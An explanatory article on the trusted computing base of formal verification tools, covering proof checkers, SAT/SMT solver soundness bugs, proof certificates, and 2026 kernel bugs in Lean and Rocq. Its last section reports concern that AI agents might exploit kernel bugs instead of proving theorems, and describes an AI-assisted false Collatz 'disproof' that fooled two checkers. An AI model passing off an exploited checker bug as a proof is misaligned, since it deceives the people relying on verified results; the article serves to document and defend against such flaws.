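# The trusted computing base of formal verification tools

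## What has to be trusted when a tool reports a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a chip or a control system behaves as its designers intended. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Such proofs are long and tedious, so people leave most of the work to software. A *verifier* is a program that decides whether a system has a stated property. Many verifiers pass the hard part to a *solver*, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical or arithmetic constraints. In a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), people or AI systems write the proof and the software checks it.

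Verification tools are programs, and they have bugs. Some bugs can make a verifier report that a faulty program is correct. The *trusted computing base* of a verification result is all the code, hardware, specifications and assumptions that must be correct for the result to hold. Calling them "trusted" means only that the result depends on them, whether or not they deserve that trust.

### Origin of the term

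The term "trusted computing base" comes from military computer security. Nibaldi's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979), a report written under a US Department of Defense programme, defined it as the "totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". If those mechanisms work, no other program on the machine can break the security policy, however badly written that program is, so a proof about the trusted part is enough for the whole. The report also advised designers to keep every operation that security does not strictly need out of the trusted part, because low complexity is a major source of confidence.

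Designers had hoped to put all the security-critical code into one *security kernel*, but this turned out to be hard. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) explains why with the example of a print spooler. The spooler has to read everybody's files, so it runs at the highest security classification. But the kernel forbids a highly classified program to alter less classified files, since secrets could leak that way, so the spooler cannot delete an ordinary user's file after printing it. Designers therefore exempted the spooler from the rule, along with backup programs and parts of the network software. Each exempted program could now break security by itself. Rushby concluded that one has to verify the entire trusted computing base, meaning the kernel together with these "trusted processes", and complained that nobody knew exactly what to prove about the combination.

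*QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how people build verified software, credits Rushby with the concept of a trusted computing base, although Nibaldi's report is two years older. It also describes how the concept moved into verification, where correctness replaces security and a program meets its specification if the trusted components behave as expected. Rushby's difficulty carried over too, because it is easy to identify a small, carefully built core and overlook the exceptions around it when listing what must be trusted.

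### The layers

For a C program that has passed a verifier, the trusted computing base has roughly five layers.

The top layer that has to be trusted is the specification, the formal statement of what the tool is to prove. The standard example is a sorting routine whose specification requires the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that returns only zeros would satisfy that specification. Regehr, a computer scientist, calls this example silly in the blog post *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, but adds that checking the specification of real software is hard. No tool can do all of that checking. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack 1997) distinguishes whether a proof follows the rules of a logic, which a machine can check, from whether the proved formula means what people claim it means. Only a reader who understands the definitions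 can answer the second question.

The translation of the program into the tool's input must also be trusted. A verifier reasons about a mathematical model of the program, and the model can be wrong. Regehr's example is the binary search in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bentley proved the algorithm correct and then wrote it in C. In 2006 Joshua Bloch noticed that the proof fails for very large arrays. The program adds two positions to find the midpoint, and the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store, but the proof had assumed integers without a limit. A second translation happens when the verifier encodes its question for a solver. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic systems, points out that this encoding may stay in the trusted base even when the solver supports its answer with a proof that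 a proof assistant can check. The encoded question may be the wrong one, even if the solver answered it correctly.

People usually think of the trusted layer as the verifier itself and any solver it calls. Regehr observed that the vast majority of program verifiers produced no proof that anyone else could check; the "proof" was whatever happened inside the tool while it ran. The software around the verifier must also be trusted. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found two faults in the verification framework of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, that could let incorrect programs pass. Incompatible libraries triggered one, and an operating-system signal triggered the other.

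Below the verifier are the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, and the runtime (libraries, linker and operating system). CopilotVerifier checks generated C code that monitors other systems as they run. It uses the ordinary compiler Clang to produce the representation it reasons about, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) states that bugs in Clang may affect the verifier's soundness. One remedy is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in software for nuclear plants, where the developers strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that nobody has proved correct. An ordinary assembler and linker still handle CompCert's output.

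The last layer is the hardware, which has to execute instructions as its manual describes them.

### Counterexamples and proofs

The effect of an error in these layers depends on which of two answers the verifier gives, because one is easier for people to check than the other. In the binary search example, suppose a verifier has to decide whether the sum of two array positions can exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest value of a signed 32-bit integer. If it can, the tool returns a counterexample, such as the positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,300,000,000. Anyone can then run the program on those values and see it fail, without having to trust the tool.

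Now suppose the tool reports that no pair of non-negative 32-bit integers causes a failure. This answer is called *unsat*, meaning that no assignment of values satisfies the constraints that describe a failure. The user has no counterexample to run, and there are about 4.6 billion billion pairs, too many to test. The user must therefore either trust the answer or ask for a proof. Running a bogus counterexample immediately reveals the bug that produced it, but a bug that produces bogus *unsat* answers can go unnoticed for years.

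A verification tool is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. A *soundness bug* is a programming error that lets it report a false statement as proved. A tool is *complete* if it can prove every true statement of the kind it handles. Incompleteness is annoying but visible, since it shows up as a false alarm, a timeout or an answer of "unknown". Neither property is much use alone, because a tool that never reports a proof is sound and a tool that approves everything is complete. Most of the concern about trusted code is about soundness.

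A program can sometimes give evidence for a negative answer that the user can check. *Certifying Algorithms* (Mehlhorn) gives the simple example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the program prints the colouring, and the user checks each line once. If the answer is no, it prints a closed loop with an odd number of points. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, but the last point would then have the same colour as the first, which it is joined to, so no such colouring of the network can exist. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that delivers, with each output, a witness that the output is correct, which the user checks without having to trust the algorithm.

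In verification, the witness for an unsat answer is a *proof certificate*, a record that another program, the *proof checker*, uses to check the answer. Certificates are often long, but checking one is still much simpler than finding it, because the search may use any heuristic, while the checker only has to confirm that each step follows by a permitted rule.

### Three ways to shrink the trusted code

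Proof assistants have exploited this difference between searching and checking in two ways since the 1970s. In 1972, Robin Milner's system Stanford LCF kept every proof in memory. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the computer at the Stanford AI Lab could address little more than a megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared, and that proofs filled it quickly. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to store only the theorems and discard the proofs.

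That is safe only if nothing except a valid proof step can produce a theorem. Milner used the programming language to enforce this. Theorems have their own data type, *thm*, and only one small module, the *kernel*, can create values of that type. The kernel contains the axioms of the logic and one function for each rule of inference. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B"; given anything else, it returns an error. Other code can call these functions freely, but the language's type checker rejects any attempt to build a theorem without them. A bug in a hundred thousand lines of proof-search code can therefore make a search fail but cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. Isabelle and the HOL family of provers descend from this design, and the developers of KeYmaera X, a prover for physical systems, also rebuilt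 their tool around a small kernel.

An LCF-style system, in its basic form, gives an outsider nothing to check. A sceptic has to trust the kernel, as well as the compiler and runtime that enforce the type. Systems of the other design write out the low-level proof in full so that it can be checked separately. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk gave the name *de Bruijn criterion* to the requirement that a small independent program be able to check the stored proof. Somebody who distrusts the whole system can write that program. Rocq works this way. Its tactics, the commands that search for proofs, build a proof object, and the kernel checks the object however the tactic found it. Proof objects are so large that they still exhaust the memory of modern machines.

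Paulson insists that these are rival designs. Ringer and colleagues use the phrase "de Bruijn criterion" more loosely and count Isabelle among the systems that satisfy it. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because Isabelle can also produce proofs for an external checker. Ringer and colleagues report that in 2003 Andrew Appel and others tried to find out how small such a checker could be for one practical use, proofs that accompany machine code, and got it below 2,700 lines.

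Pollack advised reading the checker. If it is short and the logic is simple, understanding it takes no more effort than following an ordinary mathematical proof. He also pointed out that the code that parses and prints formulas belongs to the trusted base, because the kernel works on an internal representation of a formula while the human reads text on a screen. People often overlook this when they discuss small kernels. Wiedijk later showed that the proof assistants of the time all failed, to some extent, to read back the formulas they had printed.

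A third route is to prove the checker correct. Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, argues that this is feasible because checkers are simple, and describes earlier work in which she and her colleagues verified checkers from LEDA, a large library of algorithms, with the help of Isabelle. Whole provers can also be verified. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, list two proof assistants that have correctness proofs, Milawa and Candle.

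Proving a *verified checker* correct leads to a regress, because another prover has to check that proof. The proof is still useful because it shifts trust from a program with a handful of users to a proof assistant that thousands of unrelated projects have used. Users must also trust the checker's definition of "valid certificate", the compiler that builds the checker, and the machine that runs it.

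### The arithmetic of size

A rough calculation shows why people care about lines of code. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured. If a tool contains on average one soundness bug per 10,000 lines, and the bugs occur independently, the chance that *n* lines contain none is e^(−*n*/10,000). For a verifier of 100,000 lines, that is e^(−10), or about 0.00005, so the tool almost certainly has at least one such bug. For a checker of 2,000 lines, it is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

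The same kind of calculation applies to the layers. Suppose five parts must all work, and each independently fails 1% of the time. The probability that all five work is 0.99^5, or about 95%. Replacing one of them, such as the checker, with a part that never fails raises this only to about 96%, because it removes only that part's share of the risk.

A second proof checker adds much less assurance if it shares faults with the first. If two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of the time and their faults are independent, both will wrongly accept only 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each checker's faults are common to both, the shared faults contribute 0.1% and the independent ones add 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is roughly 0.11%, about eleven times the rate under full independence. Checkers can easily share faults, because two programmers may follow the same mistaken description of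 a logic, or both checkers may read the output of one faulty translator. Running a single checker on different compilers and processors guards against bugs in those, as Pollack notes, but not against bugs in the checker itself.

The number of lines of trusted code is an imperfect measure of risk, because lines differ in complexity, age and how heavily people have tested them. The best evidence comes from CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines that compiler's trusted base piece by piece. It reports no problems in the verified parts, and none caused by the translation of verified code into OCaml, although specialists often worry about that step and the OCaml compiler, which are both large and unverified. Most of the bugs were in the last part of the compiler, which expands and prints assembly instructions. The code there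 is tedious, has many cases and lacked systematic tests. One bug, in the routine that copies blocks of memory, produced wrong machine code on four processor architectures without any warning. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that bypassing OCaml with a smaller, purpose-built code generator would be safer, since many more people use OCaml and run into its faults.

Complexity can also cause bugs inside a kernel. Coq had about one critical bug a year, and several were in the fast evaluators its developers had added to speed up checking. One of these allowed a proof of "false" from any data type with more than 255 constructors. Monniaux and Boulmé still think it very unlikely that an honest author would hit such a bug by accident and fail to notice. If they are right, any particular result is much less likely to be wrong than the tool is to contain a soundness bug. However, their reasoning covers only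 people who are not trying to exploit a bug, and in 2026 AI helped find soundness bugs in the kernels of both Lean and Rocq.

Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after studying three verified distributed systems for eight months. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. One server crashed because its shim assumed that a single system call would always return a client's whole request. These interface parts were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. The results call for some caution because the study excluded bugs in operating systems, core verifiers and hardware, and so could hardly have found many there. Still, it shows that a few hundred new lines can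 do more damage than the simple formula suggests.

### seL4's list of assumptions

Few projects write down their trusted base. One that does is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that its C code does what its specification requires. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of handwritten ARM assembly and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts, that the kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffers correctly, and that any devices that write to memory directly are well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which does not include timing channels.

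In the entry on virtual memory, the developers acknowledge that they had to work out by hand which conditions keep the kernel's own memory accesses safe. They proved those conditions, but the proof assistant could not check whether the list was complete, so they ask readers to trust that it is.

Trusting the proof also means assuming that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly. The developers consider both assumptions very unlikely to fail and advise concerned readers to worry about the others first.

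An early account, *seL4*, listed a correct compiler among its assumptions. On some processors, an automatic tool chain now proves that the compiled binary matches the C code, so the compiler and linker no longer have to be trusted. The tool chain relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the developers admit do not offer the same assurance as Isabelle. This is still an improvement, because a bad binary is now accepted only if the compiler makes a mistake and the checking tools miss it.

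The seL4 project's defect record fits the list well. In more than 15 years of testing and use since the proof was finished in 2009, the project reports no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same years, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about compilers and hardware.

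## SAT and SMT solvers whose answers come with a checkable proof

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether some choice of values makes it true. The formula is usually a list of *clauses*, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or", and all the clauses must hold at once. An SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solver does the same for formulas that also involve integers, real numbers, strings, arrays or machine words. Each of these domains is a *theory* with its own rules.

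Many verifiers rely on SAT and SMT solvers because the question "can this program fail?" translates naturally into a formula that describes a failure. For example, Verus, a verifier for Rust, translates a program and its specification into SMT queries and accepts the program if the solver Z3 answers unsat to all of them (Philipp, 2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*). Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* attributes Z3's success with verification researchers to its usability and scalability. A program's data types map one-to-one onto Z3's, which makes translation easier than with provers for pure first-order logic, and Z3 often handles large problems quickly. Industry also uses these solvers in tools such as Amazon's Zelkova, which checks access policies for cloud services, and Microsoft's SecGuru, which checks network policies (Winterer, 2024, *Solidifying Modern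 SMT Solvers*).

### Wrong answers from mature solvers

Researchers look for wrong answers by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. By 2010, fuzzing had shown that SAT solvers were less correct than people had hoped. Early fuzzers for SMT solvers mostly found crashes. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, explain that these tools generated formulas whose correct answer nobody knew, so a wrong answer was detected only if two solvers disagreed.

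Fuzzing papers usually count any wrong answer as a soundness bug, including a sat answer for an unsatisfiable formula. Only a wrong unsat answer makes a verifier approve a faulty program, so these counts overstate the danger to verification. Mansur and colleagues call only wrong unsat answers "critical".

Three campaigns that began in 2019 changed the solvers' reputation. *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes the first, which used a tool called YinYang to merge two formulas with the same known answer. Suppose one formula requires x > 0 and x > 1, and the other requires y < 0 and y < 1. Both are satisfiable. YinYang introduces a new variable z = x + y, then replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x. The merged formula might require x > 0, z − y > 1, z − x < 0 and y < 1. The values x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 satisfy it, so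 a solver that returns unsat is wrong.

In four months, YinYang generated about 800 million formulas and found 24 soundness bugs in Z3 and five in CVC4, the other leading solver. Eight of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for three years, and two of the CVC4 bugs had gone unnoticed for two years. On one string formula, both solvers gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

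Mansur and colleagues' tool, STORM, also produces formulas with a known answer. It picks values for the variables of an existing formula and works out which parts are true under those values. It builds new formulas from these parts, tracks whether each is true, and negates the false ones. Every formula it gives the solver is therefore true under the chosen values, so an unsat answer must be wrong. Its developers ran it on seven mature solvers and found 29 critical bugs. One was in a string solver inside Z3, and a developer of that solver said the bug had existed for a long time, although other fuzzers had specifically targeted string solvers.

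*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes the third tool, OpFuzz, which is only 212 lines long. OpFuzz replaces an operator in an existing formula with another of the same type, such as "equals" with "greater than", and compares the solvers' answers. One formula it produced was 2a/a = a/a = 1. The standard input language for SMT solvers does not fix the value of division by zero, so 0/0 may have any value as long as it is always the same one. If a = 0, both fractions are 0/0, and giving 0/0 the value 1 satisfies the formula, but Z3 answered unsat. In a year OpFuzz found 184 soundness bugs, 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4.

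According to Winterer, the project behind YinYang and OpFuzz had reported 483 soundness bugs by July 2024, 395 in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 and its successor cvc5. Developers had fixed 349 of them. At an illustrative rate of one soundness bug per 10,000 lines, Z3's roughly 436,000 lines of code in 2020 would have contained about 44. The 395 include wrong sat answers and bugs introduced during the project's five years, but the illustrative rate still looks too low for a solver.

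Later fuzzing campaigns have had to keep up with new solver features. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) uses a language model to turn the documentation of each theory into a program that generates expressions in that theory. The fuzzer replaces parts of formulas that had triggered earlier bugs with these expressions, then compares the results of Z3 and cvc5. If only one solver has a feature, the fuzzer compares versions of that solver. About ten million test formulas led to 45 bug reports. Only four were for soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5, and most of the rest were for crashes. Three of the Z3 bugs, though not necessarily soundness bugs, had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

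The fall from 184 soundness bugs to four may partly reflect better solvers. Winterer's tests of successive versions also suggest that recent releases of both solvers are more correct. But the campaigns differed in length and method, and wrong unsat answers are still being found. In November 2026 Philipp reported several, found by checking solvers against one another, against exhaustive enumeration and against verified checkers. One formula requires that B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, that B contains 0, and that the union of B with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies this, but Z3 returned unsat in its default configuration, even in a build that included recent fixes to its finite-set reasoning.

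Two solvers for machine words, Boolector and an older release of Bitwuzla, gave wrong unsat answers because they linked a local definition to the wrong variable. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* traces another bug to a misplaced overflow check. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

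### A proof made of clauses

SAT solvers were the first to offer a practical remedy, because their search produces most of the proof as a by-product. The solver guesses a value for a variable and follows the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a *learned clause* that rules out the guesses responsible, backs up and tries again. Once the clauses contradict each other without any guess, the answer is unsat, and the learned clauses, listed in order, form a proof of it.

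Take these four clauses over two variables:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

No assignment satisfies all four clauses, and proving this takes two steps. The first adds the clause (a). To check it, assume that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, but clause 2 forces b to be false, so (a) follows from the original clauses and becomes clause 5. The second step adds the *empty clause*, which contains nothing that could be true and so represents a contradiction. Checking this step requires no assumption, because clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then forces b to be true, and clause 4 is violated.

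Each check uses only *unit propagation*, which finds a clause in which all options but one are already false and makes the remaining option true. This step is simple enough to do by hand, and a computer can repeat it millions of times.

The two usual file formats differ in how much they tell the checker. DRAT, the older one, records each added clause, and also each deleted clause so that the checker can free memory. It leaves out the reasons. LRAT gives every clause a number and adds a *hint*, the numbers of the clauses to use, in order. With 1 standing for a, 2 for b and 0 marking the end of a list, the whole proof looks like this:

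| Step | Clause added | In DRAT | In LRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (a) | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| 6 | empty clause | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

The last LRAT line means that clause 6 is empty and that the checker should look at clauses 5, 3 and 4. An LRAT checker does no searching, but a DRAT checker has to find those three clauses itself. This is trivial with four clauses, but with millions it requires clever data structures, and so more code that could contain mistakes.

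Both formats also allow steps that do not follow logically from the earlier clauses but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A solver needs these steps, for example, to introduce a new variable as shorthand for part of the formula. Such steps take more work to check.

When a solver writes only DRAT, a separate, unverified tool usually works out the hints and converts the file to LRAT (Tan, 2024, *Covering the Last Mile in Trustworthy Automated Reasoning with CakeML*). Nobody has to trust this tool, because a wrong hint only makes the final check fail.

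Proofs for hard problems are large. Philipp's test collection of 206 LRAT proofs takes up 21 gigabytes, and the largest is 4.6 gigabytes. No person could read a proof that long, so trust in the solver's answer depends on the checker.

Simple checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found that lrat-check, an unverified LRAT checker, accepts an empty clause with no hints, so a "proof" consisting of that single line passes for any formula, including satisfiable ones. A second checker, lrat-trim, accepted a clause of the form "x or not x" as a reason for setting a variable, although such a clause is always true and forces nothing. The standard DRAT checker, drat-trim, treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8 and found a contradiction between 8 and −8 in a satisfiable formula that actually contained 8 and −10. This last fault is in the code that reads the file, which Pollack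 had warned belongs to the trusted base.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

The checker cake_lpr is proved correct down to its machine code. It is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. Tan describes how the developers verify and compile the checker inside HOL4. Usually, people verify a program in a proof assistant, export it to an ordinary language and compile it with an ordinary compiler. Using CakeML removes the exporter, the compiler and the assembler from the trusted base, along with unverified code for parsing and reading files.

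The final theorem is that if cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the input file exists and its contents parse to an unsatisfiable formula. The program may run out of memory and stop, but this cannot produce a false verdict. The developers also proved that the parser recovers any formula that the matching printer has written. This rules out many parsing mistakes, but it does not guarantee that another program reads the file the same way.

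A reader must still trust HOL4's kernel, the formal model of the processor, the assumptions about how the operating system reads and writes files, and the hardware. The reader must also accept the theorem's definitions of "parse" and "unsatisfiable". The CakeML project as a whole contained almost 700,000 lines of definitions and proofs in June 2024, but the reader doesn't need to trust most of them, because HOL4 checks the proofs.

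More recently, Philipp directed AI agents to write verified checkers, and no human reviewed the code or the proofs. For LRAT, the agents wrote a reference checker in Isabelle and a fast one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. The fast checker has 7,677 lines, but the Isabelle specification of what an LRAT checker must guarantee has only 26, which a person can read in a few minutes. The fast checker also relies on 276 lines that restate the specification for Verus, 434 lines of trusted input and output code, Verus itself, and the Rust compiler.

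At one stage, a version of the fast checker with two exit calls swapped passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the theorem covered the checking but not the printing. The agents then extended the proof to the point where the program chooses its verdict, and froze the code that prints the verdict. The theorem for cake_lpr covers the printed text, so it rules out this kind of error.

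Verified proof checkers can be fast. *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL*, a 2023 paper, describes the checker lrat-trim; CaDiCaL is a leading SAT solver. Philipp's verified Rust checker is as fast as lrat-trim on one processor thread and takes 38% of lrat-trim's time on eight. It is also about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, measured on 29 proofs of up to 150 megabytes. These timings are only a rough guide because they come from one laptop that was doing other work. Philipp's checker also gives a weaker guarantee than cake_lpr because it depends on an unverified compiler and cake_lpr does not.

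### Why SMT proofs are harder

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, but clauses alone cannot justify the SMT solver's answers. For example, a query might require that a = b, that a property p holds of a, and that p does not hold of b. The SAT solver treats these as three unrelated statements that could all be true. The contradiction appears only after the SMT solver adds a *theory lemma*, a clause that is always true in the theory. Here the lemma is that either a ≠ b, or p does not hold of a, or p holds of b. Unit propagation then finishes the proof. A checker therefore needs a rule for equality to confirm that the lemma is valid.

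Each theory needs its own proof rules. For linear arithmetic, a certificate can list one multiplier for each inequality. For example, the multipliers 2, 3 and 1 show that x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and 2x + 3y ≤ 9 cannot all hold. Twice the first inequality plus three times the second gives 2x + 3y ≥ 10, which contradicts the third. The checker only has to multiply and add. There is no such uniform method for strings, floating-point numbers or products of variables.

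The solver also changes the formula before solving it. It simplifies terms, replaces "there exists an x" with a newly named constant or function, and applies statements about all x to particular cases. Each change can introduce an error, so the certificate has to justify it. Solver developers would therefore have to record the reasons for each change in code that they wrote for speed. SAT techniques that add clauses that merely preserve satisfiability are unsound once theories are present, so Philipp's SMT format excludes such clauses.

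The sizes of Philipp's checkers reflect the difference. The SMT specification takes 489 lines of Isabelle, compared with 26 for LRAT, and the fast SMT checker has 45,908 lines of Rust, compared with 7,677 for the LRAT checker. Machine words and floating-point numbers need a separate checker with another 895 lines of specification.

The solver cvc5 can produce proofs in Alethe, a common format for SMT proofs, and a stand-alone program called Carcara checks them. Philipp notes that Carcara is unverified and skips some steps. SMTCoq's checker runs inside Rocq, where its developers verified it. Another approach, proof reconstruction, repeats the solver's reasoning in a proof assistant, whose kernel then checks every inference. The tool lean-smt does this in Lean for cvc5's proofs, and Isabelle has its own version. According to Philipp, the existing tools that avoid Carcara's weaknesses cover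 only some of a solver's rules, theories or preprocessing.

In Philipp's own project, the agents extended Z3 to write a certificate with each unsat answer. Any step that Z3 cannot justify is marked as a hole, which always fails the check. The target was narrow, but the verified checkers accepted a certificate for every one of the 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. Checking took about as long as Verus's original run. It also removed a circular dependency, since Verus had used Z3 to verify the fast checkers.

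Of the queries behind the 100% figure, 3,533 come from the three fast checkers themselves and 193 from small example packages. An agent wrote some of those packages before the format existed, to find out what it would have to support. On Verus's standard library the share fell to 95.9%, which left 87 proof obligations that depended on trusting Z3. Many of these involved nonlinear arithmetic. The theories the format does not cover include strings, where the OpFuzz campaign found the most soundness bugs in Z3, with 56 of the 157 in the two main string logics.

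### From the original problem to the formula

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a particular formula is unsatisfiable. A person or program must first translate the original question into that formula, and the certificate does not cover the translation.

Sundance, a new SMT solver for verifying programs, gave a wrong answer with a proof that passed the checker. Solvers let a user add a temporary assumption, ask a question and then withdraw the assumption, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. Philipp gave it a script that assumed x = 1, withdrew this, assumed x = 2 and asked whether the result was satisfiable. The correct answer is sat, with x = 2. Sundance combined both assumptions, answered unsat and produced a proof. The verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the combined assumptions. Philipp's SMT checkers avoid this error by reading the original script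 themselves and accepting only assumptions still in force.

One way to avoid having to trust the encoding is to verify the program that produces it. Tan describes a checker for graph problems, such as finding the largest group of points that are all connected to each other. Its verified front end reads the graph, produces the constraints and translates the conclusion back into a statement about the graph. Each kind of problem needs its own verified front end, and Tan names reusable libraries of encoders as an open challenge.

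The alternative is to check each translation afterward. Philipp did this for the last stage of Verus, which turns an intermediate language into SMT queries. It required a formal definition of what the intermediate language means. The agents' own tests passed every time, but the definition failed four of its six reviews. In the fourth, a reviewer built a file containing a symbol that two trusted parsers split differently, and the system certified a false result.

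The earlier stages, from Rust to the intermediate language, remain unchecked because checking them would require a formal definition of Verus's source language. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in these stages in the version of Verus that the project used. One arises because Verus treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal. Any of the three lets a user write an ordinary program that Verus accepts although its specification is false. In each case, Z3 correctly returns unsat for the query it receives, and the certificate passes every check.

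## Soundness bugs that AI helped find in the Lean and Rocq kernels

A verified checker such as cake_lpr or SMTCoq is only as trustworthy as the kernel of the proof assistant in which its developers verified it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs. They also wrote so many long Lean proofs that some users wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem.

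Anyone looking for a soundness bug in a kernel tries to get it to accept a proof of *False*, a proposition that by definition has no proof. *False* implies every statement, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it will also accept a proof of any other statement.

In March 2026, before AI helped find bugs in Lean, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven proofs of False in Rocq. Monniaux and Boulmé had earlier put the rate of critical bugs in Coq, as Rocq was then called, at about one a year.

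The Lean bugs followed in July. Lean's kernel usually checks detailed proof terms that a component called the *elaborator* produces from source text. Users can also write *metaprograms*, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can build terms or send definitions straight to the kernel. Every tactic is a metaprogram, but an attacker can also use one to give the kernel input that the elaborator would never produce.

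On 22 July the Lean developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel already rejected definitions and theorems that contained leftover free variables, which are placeholders that mean something only inside an unfinished proof, but it did not check for them in *opaque* declarations, whose contents the rest of a proof cannot unfold. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use this to prove False, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with the recommended tool, *comparator*, which works from an exported copy of the proof.

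### How one proof fooled two checkers

The next bug did affect them, and it came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing had found no counterexample. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which an AI had helped to write in Lean. It contained no *sorry*, the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof, and the kernel accepted it.

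In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains that the bug was in the kernel's handling of *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values; a list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. The type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in this case a special list for trees, and treats the two types as a pair.

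A *phantom* parameter is a type parameter that appears nowhere in the type's data. For example, a type of lengths might take a unit as a parameter to prevent adding metres to feet, even though it stores only a number. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped any expression supplied for a phantom parameter before type-checking the rest. An ill-typed expression could therefore escape the check, which was enough to derive False.

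The elaborator does check those arguments, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. A metaprogram could trigger it by sending the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

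Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official kernel missed, but the copy used was a week old and had a different bug. It did not verify the name of a record's type when an expression took a field out of the record. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the fix was about a week old when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The part of the false proof that the official kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept.

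Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner, who works on Lean at its developer, the Lean FRO, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

Two unrelated bugs were needed to make both checkers accept the false proof, so redundancy did make it harder to construct. Redundancy helped less than the earlier calculation would suggest, because that calculation assumed that faults occur at random, whereas an attacker can choose the input. The official kernel's bug was especially useful to an attacker because it left a place to put almost anything, including whatever would make the second checker accept the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) makes the same point and urges users who face malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean. A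 deliberate attack can defeat both checkers if each has one usable bug at the time, however rarely either fails on ordinary proofs.

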